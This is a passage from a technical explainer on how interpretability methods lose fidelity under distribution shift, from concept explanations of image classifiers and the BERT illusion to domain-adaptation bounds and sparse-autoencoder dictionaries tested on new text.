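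Both datasets have concept labels, so Ramaswamy and colleagues could have settled the question with the data they had. They could have matched the concept names, applied each explanation to the other dataset's photographs and counted how often its predictions matched the network's. If the ADE20k explanation did about as well on Pascal photographs as the Pascal explanation, the difference in weights would matter little to someone who only wants to predict the network's output.

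The difference between the explanations would still matter to someone who wants to know what the network responds to. They would think from the Pascal explanation, but not from the ADE20k one, that dogs affect whether the network predicts a corn field. Even if fidelity were high on both datasets, they couldn't tell from that which explanation was right.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

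The problem also arises with text, and with methods that don't use lists of labelled concepts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model, by looking at the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly. They used 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia datasets, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and reported a historical event. In the novels, the top sentences described a character taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Each pattern would have been convincing on its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

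Random directions in the model's activation space looked as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of the activation space, so a linear classifier can usually identify which collection a sentence comes from. Second, the model places similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences in any direction are likely to come from the same cluster and have something in common, even if the direction has no simple meaning. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. Some annotators found nearly three times as many patterns per direction as others.

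The researchers also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23–30% of neuron-word pairs in any one collection and 1.9% in all four, so most relationships that appear in one collection don't hold across all of them. Chance would produce almost none in all four, however, so a few directions do seem to have a meaning that holds across different kinds of text.

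This study used only 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and the annotators knew which collection each set of sentences came from. But they described the patterns in their own words, so the study rules out differences in the datasets' vocabularies as the cause of the ADE20k and Pascal results.

A more varied dataset may help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results are less exposed to the illusion because its example texts come from the Pile, a mixture of many text collections, and each set of examples draws on at least two of those collections. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be misleading if its highest activations all came from one kind of text.

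### Choosing a probe dataset

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose distribution is similar to that of the network's training data. They admit that this is "easier said than done", because few large datasets have concept labels. Labelling a new dataset would be slow, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that it could only reveal concepts someone had already thought to look for.

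Matching the probe dataset to the training data may also be the wrong goal. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiment, the network was trained on images with several objects but had to classify images with one. Vectors fitted to images like the training data detected concepts in the task images less accurately than vectors fitted to single objects. The images came from Elements, a simple synthetic dataset, so the gap may differ in size for photographs. Still, if a hospital uses a network on images unlike its training data, an explanation should work on the hospital's images.

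Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. This advice is easier to follow because no dataset has to be a perfect match. A concept that keeps its weight in all of them is less likely to reflect the habits of one set of photographers or annotators. Keeping only such concepts would leave each of the ten scenes above with at most one top concept, such as "bed" for bedrooms and "tree" for tree farms. The resulting explanations would be more trustworthy but would reproduce much less of the network's output.

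When only one labelled dataset is available, researchers can still measure how much an explanation depends on the chance selection of images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws many random samples from the probe dataset, with replacement, and labels the neuron again with each one. This gives a probability for each label instead of a single answer. If "tent" were chosen for neuron 257 in only 40% of the samples, that label would be unreliable. Even a label chosen every time could change on Pascal, because every sample would contain the same kinds of photographs as ADE20k.

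## Measuring and bounding the loss of fidelity under distribution shift

An explanation fitted to ADE20k may match the network less often on Pascal or on new images from a hospital. Measuring this loss takes three numbers: the explanation's fidelity on the probe dataset, its fidelity on the new images, and the fidelity of a second explanation fitted to the new images. The first two show how far fidelity falls. Some of that fall may occur because the new images are harder to explain with the available concepts, so comparing the second and third numbers shows how much comes from fitting to the wrong dataset.

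A change of dataset is a covariate shift if it changes which inputs occur but not the right output for each input. If the inputs are whole photographs and the right output is a network's prediction, the right output stays the same, because the network gives a photograph the same class in any dataset. If the inputs are the concepts in each photograph, the right output can change. Suppose the network predicts "bedroom" for 90% of the ADE20k photographs that contain a bed, most of which show whole rooms, but for only 40% of those in Pascal, most of which show an animal on a bed. A surrogate that predicts "bedroom" whenever there is a bed then agrees with the network on 90% of these photographs in ADE20k but only 40% in Pascal, although neither the network nor the meaning of "bed" has changed.

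### Why the best fit depends on the data

A surrogate can also lose fidelity because it is too simple to represent the network's function. Suppose a network's bedroom score is the square of a single feature *x*, and the surrogate must be a straight line. In one dataset *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in another between 1 and 2. Least squares gives a different line for each dataset, and the table shows the *R*² of both lines on both datasets.

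| Best line | *x* between 0 and 1 | *x* between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* − 1/6, fitted to the first dataset | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| 3*x* − 13/6, fitted to the second dataset | −14.1 | 0.99 |

Each line is an excellent surrogate on its own dataset but does worse than a constant guess on the other. A researcher who saw only the 0.94 would not know that the surrogate fails on the other dataset.

If the surrogate could include *x*², its best fit would be the same on both datasets. Tian (2024) gives the general argument in *Lecture 3*. When a model can express the true relation, the true parameters give the lowest expected loss for every input, and therefore the lowest average loss on any mixture of inputs. A refitted output layer meets this condition because it can express the network's logits exactly, but a short list of concepts almost never meets it.

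### What reweighting can repair

The usual remedy is to give more weight to the probe images that resemble the new ones. The standard reference for this method is Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). The method sets

weight of an image = (how common it is in the new data) / (how common it is in the probe data)

With these weights, the average loss on the probe images estimates the average loss on the new ones. Suppose the probe dataset has 9,000 images with *x* between 0 and 1, and 1,000 with *x* between 1 and 2. To explain the network on the second range, we give the 9,000 images a weight of 0 and the other 1,000 a weight of 10. The regression then returns approximately 3*x* − 13/6, the best line for that range, but it uses only a tenth of the images.

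If the probe dataset had no photographs with *x* above 1, no weights would help. Reweighting works only if every kind of input in the new data also occurs in the probe data.

Reweighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the condition holds. Dogs appear in 0.5% of ADE20k's photographs and 12% of Pascal's, so matching Pascal's share of dogs means giving each ADE20k dog photograph a weight of 24 and every other photograph a weight of 0.88. The 60 or so dog photographs in the training set then make up 12% of the total weight. By the standard formula, the 11,839 weighted photographs are equivalent to about 3,200 unweighted ones, and this weighting corrects for only one concept.

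Weights based on concept labels can change how often dogs or beds occur, but they also can't correct for how the images are framed, since ADE20k mostly shows whole bedrooms and Pascal shows close-ups. Weights based on the network's features could in principle favour the few close-ups in ADE20k, but it is hard to estimate how common an image is in a 512-dimensional space.

Reweighting also doesn't make a simple surrogate more expressive, so improving its fit on some inputs worsens its fit on the rest. In the example, the line that scores 0.99 on the second range scores −14.1 on the first.

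*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that reweighting can be harmful. It constructs pairs of tasks that a learner can't tell apart using its training data. Reweighting reduces the error from 100% to almost zero on one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% on the other. The learner never sees the right answers for the new data, but someone explaining a network can get the answers they need by running the network on the new images, which takes very little computation. If software can also compute the concept scores, we can measure the surrogate's fidelity on the new images directly, or fit a new surrogate to them, without reweighting.

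Concept scores may be wrong on a new dataset, and checking them requires someone to label the new images. For example, a "striped" vector fitted to photographs of fabric will still return a score for an X-ray or a cartoon, whether or not that score is correct.

### A bound on concept errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues address this case with a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Call the images used to fit a concept vector the auxiliary data and the images it has to work on the task data. In words, the theorem is

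task error ≤ auxiliary error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + joint error

and it holds with any chosen probability short of certainty, such as 95%.

- The auxiliary error is how often the vector gets the concept wrong on images like those used to fit it.
- The divergence measures how different the two datasets look to classifiers of the same type as the concept vector. For any two such classifiers, find the share of auxiliary images on which they disagree and the share of task images on which they disagree. The divergence is twice the largest possible gap between these shares, so it runs from 0 to 2.
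- The sampling term allows for having only a finite number of images from each dataset.
- The joint error belongs to the single classifier that does best on both datasets together. It is the sum of that classifier's two error rates.

To follow the proof with numbers, suppose the "striped" vector is wrong on 2% of auxiliary images, the best shared classifier is wrong on 1% of each dataset, and the divergence is 0.2. The vector and the shared classifier can disagree on at most 2% + 1% = 3% of auxiliary images, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate can be higher on task images by at most half of 0.2, or 10 percentage points, so they disagree on at most 13% of task images. The shared classifier is wrong on 1% of task images, so the vector is wrong on at most 13% + 1% = 14%. The formula also gives 2% + 10% + 2% =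 14%.

This leaves out the sampling term, which is large for realistic features. For a linear classifier on ResNet18's 512 features, with 11,839 images from each dataset and 95% confidence, the term is about 3.7. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the full bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 29 million images from each dataset. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as a constant, which is reasonable for ranking auxiliary datasets of equal size, but the result is no longer a guaranteed bound.

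They also treat the joint error as negligible, arguing that under covariate shift a concept means the same thing in both datasets, so one rule is right for both. But a linear concept vector also has to be able to express that rule. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues' paper contains a simple counterexample. Suppose the auxiliary images, which all lack the concept, lie at the odd positions along a line, and the task images, which all contain it, lie at the even positions. No position has two different labels, so covariate shift holds, and the datasets are so finely interleaved that the divergence is close to zero. Yet a classifier that cuts the line at one point has a joint error of almost 1. The example is artificial, but it shows that covariate shift and a small divergence don't guarantee a small error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise states that if the best shared classifier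 is bad, making the two datasets look alike can't bring the task error down.

### Telling two datasets apart

The divergence has a practical advantage over the other terms, which is that estimating it requires no concept labels for the task. Researchers mix images from both datasets and train a classifier to say which dataset each one came from. If this classifier is wrong on a share *ε* of new images, then

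divergence ≈ 2 × (1 − 2*ε*)

The divergence ranges from 0, when the classifier is wrong half the time and so does no better than guessing, to 2, when it is never wrong. The divergence of 0.2 in the "striped" example corresponds to an error of 45%, so the classifier can barely distinguish the datasets. If it were wrong on only 20% of images, the divergence would be 1.2, and the bound on the task error would rise from 14% to 64%.

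Real datasets are often easy to tell apart, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose every auxiliary image has a thin white border and no task image does. The classifier can reach zero error using only the border, which puts the bound above 100%, even though the border may not affect whether the "striped" vector works.

The estimate can also be too low. Ben-David and Blitzer's team point out that a trained linear classifier gives a lower bound on the divergence, whereas the theorem needs an upper bound, which is computationally intractable. Training may miss the best linear classifier, and even the best one can underestimate the divergence, because the theorem's divergence covers regions that take two classifiers to mark out. For example, if the task images lie in the middle of a line and the auxiliary images lie at both ends, one cut leaves an error of 25% and gives an estimated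 divergence of 1, although the true value is 2 because two cuts separate the datasets perfectly. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates a similar case, in which a nonlinear classifier separates two mixed samples fairly well after a linear one fails.

The number that researchers calculate therefore measures how much two datasets differ, and is not an upper bound on the error. Ben-David and Blitzer's team used it this way. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product, then tested them on reviews of clothing. The classifiers made more mistakes when the original product was further from clothing by this measure. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was too large for the bound to be very informative.

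*From Approximation to Emergence* describes a newer approach called testable learning. The method receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either return a predictor with low error or reject the target data. An explanation method with this option could reject images too unlike its probe dataset instead of explaining the network's behaviour on them.

### Concept vectors on distant images

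In the Elements experiment by Schmalwasser and colleagues, concept accuracy for vectors fitted to abstract patterns fell from 98% on other patterns to 77% on the task images, which show single objects. Even the 77% may overstate how well the vectors detect concepts, because most concepts are absent from any one image. For example, if the 36 classes came from three colours, three shapes and four textures, marking every concept absent would score 70%.

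The faults in the concept scores did not reduce the accuracy of an output layer trained on them, which classified 100% of the objects correctly, while the fixed rule got only 21% right. The trained layer was fitted to the task images, so it could learn what each score indicated in those images, regardless of the score's name. A surrogate fitted entirely to abstract patterns would not necessarily have reached 100%.

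The bound applies to errors in predicting concepts, which can differ greatly from errors in the output, so it doesn't bound the loss of fidelity. Vectors fitted to several objects that all share the concept lost more concept accuracy than those fitted to abstract patterns (30 points against 21), but the fixed rule still got 99% of the objects right with them. Shift can also increase concept accuracy. Vectors fitted to images in which at least one object had the concept were 82% accurate on such images and 89% accurate on single objects, probably because images with one object are easier.

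Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether the estimated divergence predicts the gap between the vectors' error rates on the auxiliary and task data, using each of the four kinds of image in turn as each dataset. The correlation was above 0.9. It was above 0.85 when they repeated the test with Broden and the bird photographs of CUB, matching concepts such as "beak" and "bill".

These correlations are encouraging, but the design probably inflates them. Some comparisons pair a kind of image with itself, so both the divergence and the gap are bound to be near zero. More importantly, the positive examples of each concept came from the auxiliary data and the negative examples from the task data. A "striped" vector fitted to striped abstract patterns and unstriped single objects can succeed by telling patterns from objects. It would then mark stripes as absent in every task image, because all of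 those images show objects. The easier the datasets are to tell apart, the better this shortcut works during fitting and the worse the vector does on the task, so the divergence and the gap would rise together even if the concepts looked the same in both datasets. Taking positive and negative examples from the same dataset would remove the shortcut.

The measure is still useful because it is easy to compute and needs only unlabelled task images. A researcher could use it to choose among probe datasets, then label a few hundred task images to check the concepts that matter most.

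### Surrogates for house prices and insurance costs

A surrogate's fidelity under distribution shift is simple to measure when the dataset already contains the shifted inputs. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict California house prices, using the middle 80% of homes by local income. He fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions, then also tested the two models on the poorest and richest tenths. The two error columns give the typical distance between the predicted and true prices, in the dataset's units.

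| Homes | *R*² between surrogate and network | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |

Fidelity held up among the richest homes and collapsed among the poorest, so the effect of a shift depends on its direction. Eshbaugh attributes the collapse to the network's highly nonlinear behaviour at low incomes. That may be right, but *R*² can also fall because the network's predictions vary less. If they had half the variance among the poorest homes that they had in the middle group, an *R*² of 0.65 would fall to about 0.30 with no increase in the surrogate's errors. Reporting the average difference between the surrogate's predictions and the network's would show which explanation is correct.

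Fidelity can stay nearly the same while the network's accuracy falls. For the richest homes, the network's error was nearly twice as large as in the middle group, and the surrogate predicted the true prices better than the network did, but the *R*² between the surrogate's and the network's predictions hardly changed. Someone monitoring only fidelity would not have noticed that the network was failing.

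Eshbaugh found a similar mismatch without any shift, in data on medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an *R*² of 0.92. The network predicted the true costs with an *R*² of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression and only 0.67 for the surrogate. The 8% of variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate missed evidently included much of what made the network better than a linear model.

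The surrogate did much worse than the regression, which is odd because both are linear. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear fit to its predictions would be the same as the best linear fit to the real costs. The gap of 0.11 must therefore come from systematic errors in the network, from the fitting, or from chance in a small test set.

These are small experiments, with networks of one or two hidden layers, and the surrogates use raw inputs such as income instead of concepts. They show that a surrogate's fidelity can fall sharply in one part of the data and hold steady in another, but not how large the fall would be for a scene classifier.

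### Simplified language models

In an earlier study, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of loss in text. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and then replaced parts of them with simpler versions. These simplified models have no named concepts, but researchers often study such models to work out what a network is doing.

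Their first task used strings of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket. The network had to predict which closing bracket comes next, which meant keeping track of the most recent bracket still open. It did this almost perfectly, even for arrangements it had never seen, but it was right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer, which looks up the open bracket. They ran 1,000 training strings through the network and kept only the directions in which the layer's activations varied most. With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original still predicted correctly, but the simplified network often did not. Grouping the activations into clusters had a similar effect.

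Suppose, for example, that a network's output is the sum of two independent features, and on the training data their variances are 99 and 1. A surrogate that keeps only the first has an *R*² of 0.99. If the second feature's variance rises to 99 on new data, the surrogate's *R*² falls to 0.5. In the bracket network, the main directions seemed to capture whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. That information is often sufficient for familiar strings but not for harder ones.

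Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the directions from more varied data might therefore close some of the gap. They doubt that it would always work, because a feature can be important for the output and still account for little of the variation.

A simplification that uses no data can also fail. A simplified network whose layer attended only to the highest-scoring bracket matched the original on everything except deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. Using it to predict the original network's behaviour would therefore have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings.

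Their second task was closer to practical use. They trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for predictions that require exact copying, such as repeating a variable name used earlier in the function. Among predictions of this kind that the original network got right, simplifying one particular head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which are easier to guess from nearby text. Unlike in the bracket task, deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference.

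Friedman and colleagues caution that they studied only small models and simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a chain of components could produce larger gaps, because errors from each component would carry into the next.

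## Sparse features in language models and their fidelity on new text

Sparse autoencoders, which Kumar and Ahuja tested on image classifiers, keep far more directions than Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers but use only a few at a time. Researchers train them on a model's activations without concept labels, then try to describe each direction in words. The training text has the same role that ADE20k or Pascal had for image classifiers, so the autoencoder may also reproduce the model less well on other text.

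### How a dictionary rewrites activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For every token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, rewrite this list *x* in two steps:

*z* = TopK(*E*(*x* − *b*))

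*x̂* = *D z* + *b*

The encoder *E* gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder *D* holds one direction per feature, multiplies each direction by its feature's score and adds up the results. Training adjusts *E*, *D* and the constant *b* to minimise the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*.

Suppose *x* is (3, 5), *b* is zero and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder scores each direction by how far *x* extends along it, the scores are 3, 5 and 5.8. With *k* = 1, only the last feature stays active, and *x̂* is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64). This single feature reconstructs *x* with a squared error of about 1% of the squared length of *x*.

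A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and predicts the block's output. It can therefore replace the block, while a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the activations at one point.

### The rise in prediction loss

To measure fidelity, researchers replace *x* with *x̂* in the model, run the remaining layers, and record how much the prediction loss rises. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A rise of 0.28 lowers the typical probability of that token by 24%.

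Many papers convert the rise into a percentage:

loss recovered = 1 − (rise with *x̂*) / (rise with all zeros)

Comparing against zeroed activations makes almost any dictionary look good, because a model whose residual stream is all zeros is useless. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024), a sparse autoencoder for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, raised the loss on web text by 0.28 and recovered 97.1% of the loss added by zeroing. These figures imply that zeroing the activations raises the loss by about 9.7, which divides the typical probability of the right token by about 16,000.

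Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding comparison, based on how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. Their largest sparse autoencoder had 16 million features and recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Loss falls slowly as training continues, so a small increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training compute.

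A later test on a model much smaller than GPT-4 gave similar results. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used Pythia 160M, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Adding one sparse autoencoder raised the model's loss to about that of a copy trained on 10% of the training data, and replacing one MLP block with a transcoder raised it to about that of a copy trained on 25%. Both figures are rough because the loss of the published copies doesn't fall steadily.

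Like Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, the rise in loss compares predictions with the correct answers rather than with the original model's predictions. Suppose the original model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 in one sentence and 0.2 in another, and the altered model gives 0.2 and 0.8. The average loss is the same, so the rise is zero, even though both predictions have changed. Gao and colleagues therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities directly.

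### What larger dictionaries leave out

Larger dictionaries can hold rarer features, so they reconstruct activations more accurately. But Gao and colleagues found that a curve fit their results much better if it included some error that remains however large the dictionary gets. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or plain noise, that a sparse sum of features can't capture.

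Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remaining error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map *B* that predicts the error *x* − *x̂* from *x*. If a dictionary merely lacks a direction for chemistry, its error on chemistry text is that direction times its strength, and a linear map can recover much of it. The share of variance that remains even with the map's help is

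nonlinear error = 1 − *R*²(*x*, *x̂* + *Bx*)

The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. When the number of active features stayed the same, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, and fell slightly in some other layers. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

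The nonlinear part of the error seems to differ in kind from the linear part. When Engels and colleagues trained new sparse autoencoders on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small. Both parts raised the prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

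Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search for the best features for each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. They conclude that larger dictionaries may not be the best way to explain more of a model. This conclusion partly assumes that the nonlinear error stays constant in dictionaries larger than those they tested.

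Good reconstruction also doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests four types of sparse autoencoder on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, one type reconstructed the activations well but matched only 3 of the 3,200, while the TopK type recovered 99.9%. When some features occurred more often than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them the most frequent ones.

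The features a dictionary learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares dictionaries that differ only in these weights. For one block of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. A difference between dictionaries trained on two collections of text could therefore come entirely from the starting weights.

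### Models rebuilt from features

All of these tests replace activations at a single point. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced every MLP block of an 18-layer model built at Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones:

output of block *l* ≈ Σ *D*(*j*→*l*) · *a*(*j*), summed over layers *j* up to *l*

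Here *a*(*j*) is the list of feature strengths at layer *j*, and *D*(*j*→*l*) holds the directions in which those features write to layer *l*.

With 10 million features, the rebuilt model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Agreement is defined here as it is for image classifiers, but Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original was right with less than 80% confidence. This removed the easy tokens that almost any model would get, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher.

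Errors also build up from layer to layer. If each of the 17 replaced blocks changed the answer on 4% of prompts, independently, and no later block reversed a change, agreement would fall to 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. Replacing blocks also causes a distribution shift of its own, because Ameisen and colleagues trained the features on the original model's activations, but in the rebuilt model the features receive activations altered by earlier replacements.

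To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing error back at every layer and hold the attention patterns fixed. The resulting model matches the original's output exactly, but only because the error is included, just as Zhou and colleagues' decomposition matches every logit when it includes the remainder. To test whether the two models also work the same way, Ameisen and colleagues change the strength of a feature and check whether later features respond as their graph predicts. The responses generally agreed qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations.

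The graphs themselves leave out more. Pruning a graph cuts its number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%, but hundreds of nodes can still remain. The graphs also don't explain why the model's attention moved information from one token to another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announces public software for making such graphs, describes them as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

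### Replacing features with their descriptions

A rebuilt model computes each feature's strength with learned weights and doesn't use the name someone has given the feature. A name counts as an explanation only if a reader can work out from it when the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose tested whether a language model could do this.

Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token, on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M. One language model generated a one-sentence description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. A second model, Llama 3 8B, used the description to predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how active the feature would be on the last token of a new passage. They then replaced the transcoder's real activations with the predicted ones.

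Replacing all the features gave Pythia about the same loss as deleting the block's output, so the descriptions preserved almost nothing of what the block does.

The main problem was false alarms. A reader who wrongly marks 1% of inactive features as active will produce about 327 false alarms per token, ten times the number of features that should be active. The actual rate was about 20%, or more than 6,500 features per token. Paulo and Belrose reduced this by rescaling each feature's predictions to match how often the feature is actually active. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained, but the rescaling also removed many correct predictions.

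Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" produces false positives for this feature but still gets a high score on a common test, because the test mostly rewards covering the cases where the feature is active. This is a serious problem for any explanation that relies on feature descriptions, since each description must also be right about the thousands of tokens on which its feature is inactive.

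The result may understate how well descriptions can work in general. Llama 3 8B is weak at interpreting descriptions by current standards, each description was a single sentence, and the rescaling used only 10,000 passages. When Paulo and Belrose rescaled with the exact distribution of predictions on the test passages, the descriptions outperformed deletion. They suggest writing descriptions from pairs of similar features, so that each description states how its feature differs from the other.

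### Dictionaries trained on web text and on chat

Kissane and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on web text from the Pile and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both used activations from the same chat model and had 32,768 features. The table compares their results on both kinds of text.

| Trained on | Tested on | Variance explained | Rise in loss | Active features per token |
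|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Web text | 80.8% | 0.280 | 63 |
| Web text | Chat | 75.4% | 0.502 | 75 |
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 0.390 | 57 |
| Chat | Web text | 74.2% | 0.616 | 71 |

Comparing the web dictionary with one trained on chat separates the effect of a bad fit from that of harder data. The web dictionary raises the loss by 0.222 more on chat than on web text. The chat dictionary still raises it by 0.390 on chat, so about half of the 0.222 increase (0.110) occurs because chat is harder to reconstruct, and the other half (0.112) comes from training on the wrong text. When the chat dictionary is used on web text, training on the wrong text adds 0.336. The percentage of loss recovered barely shows these differences, since it stays between 93.7% and 97.1%.

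Kissane and colleagues trained only one dictionary per dataset and averaged over 20 passages, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Still, each dictionary did better on the kind of text it was trained on by every measure, so the pattern is probably not due to chance.

The effect was larger for refusal. Chat models have a "refusal direction", the average difference between their activations on harmful and harmless requests. A single feature from the chat dictionary approximated this direction better than 32 features from the web dictionary combined. Refusals are probably too rare in web text for a dictionary of this size to include a feature for them, which fits the bias towards frequent features reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

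The training text affected how well a dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction more than the choice of model did. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations (before chat tuning) on chat data reconstructed the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text.

Researchers have proposed two ways to reduce this dependence. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains on text the model generates from only a start token, instead of outside text. It uses "faithful" to mean that the training data match the model's own distribution, and tests this partly by checking how many features recur across different random seeds. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) keeps the existing dictionary and trains a second one, SAEBoost, on the errors the first makes in the new domain. Adding the two outputs fills gaps without changing the existing features.

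### The gap between a dictionary and new text

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric account of what goes wrong. For a given kind of text, they find the *r* directions along which a model's activations have the most energy, meaning the largest average squared size. They call the space these directions span the active subspace. They also find the *r* main directions of the dictionary and compare the two subspaces:

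gap = √(2 Σ sin² θᵢ)

where the θᵢ are the *r* angles between them. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and √(2*r*) if they are at right angles. Lim and colleagues call it the "faithfulness gap", but it measures only geometry and doesn't involve the model's output.

They prove that the gap controls the projection loss, which is the average squared length of whatever disappears when someone keeps only the part of each activation that lies in the dictionary's subspace. Some loss is unavoidable with *r* directions. The excess over this minimum satisfies

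½(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁) × gap² ≤ excess loss ≤ ½(λ₁ − λₙ) × gap²

where λ₁ to λₙ are the energies of the new activations along their own main directions, from largest to smallest.

Suppose there are three directions with energies 9, 4 and 1, and *r* is 1. The best choice keeps the first direction and loses 4 + 1 = 5. If the dictionary's main direction is 30 degrees away from the first direction, gap² is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the excess loss ranges from 1.25, if the dictionary leans towards the direction with energy 4, to 2, if it leans towards the one with energy 1.

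The lower bound means that any gap reduces fidelity, provided λᵣ is larger than λᵣ₊₁. If the two are nearly equal, the bound is close to zero and a large gap may reduce fidelity very little. Another theorem shows that when the text changes, the active subspace turns by at most an amount proportional to the change in the activations' second moments (the averages of their squares and products).

But a real dictionary isn't confined to *r* directions. The GPT-2 dictionaries in the experiments have 24,576 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, and the main comparison of gaps uses only 64. A reconstruction can also use the other directions, so projection loss, reconstruction error and output error are three different quantities. Lim and colleagues acknowledge the difference, and their bound on the rise in loss needs an extra term for reconstruction error.

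Their measurements fit the account better for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. With *r* = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31.

| Dictionary | Original text | Later web text | Financial filings | Prompts that induce false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia-1.4B transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| GPT-2 sparse autoencoder | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
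| Pythia-1.4B sparse autoencoder | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The GPT-2 sparse autoencoder already has a gap of 9.76 on its original text, almost as large as the transcoder's gap on the most distant text. Its main directions never matched the active subspace well, so a change of text can't be the main reason for the mismatch.

### The correction and its results

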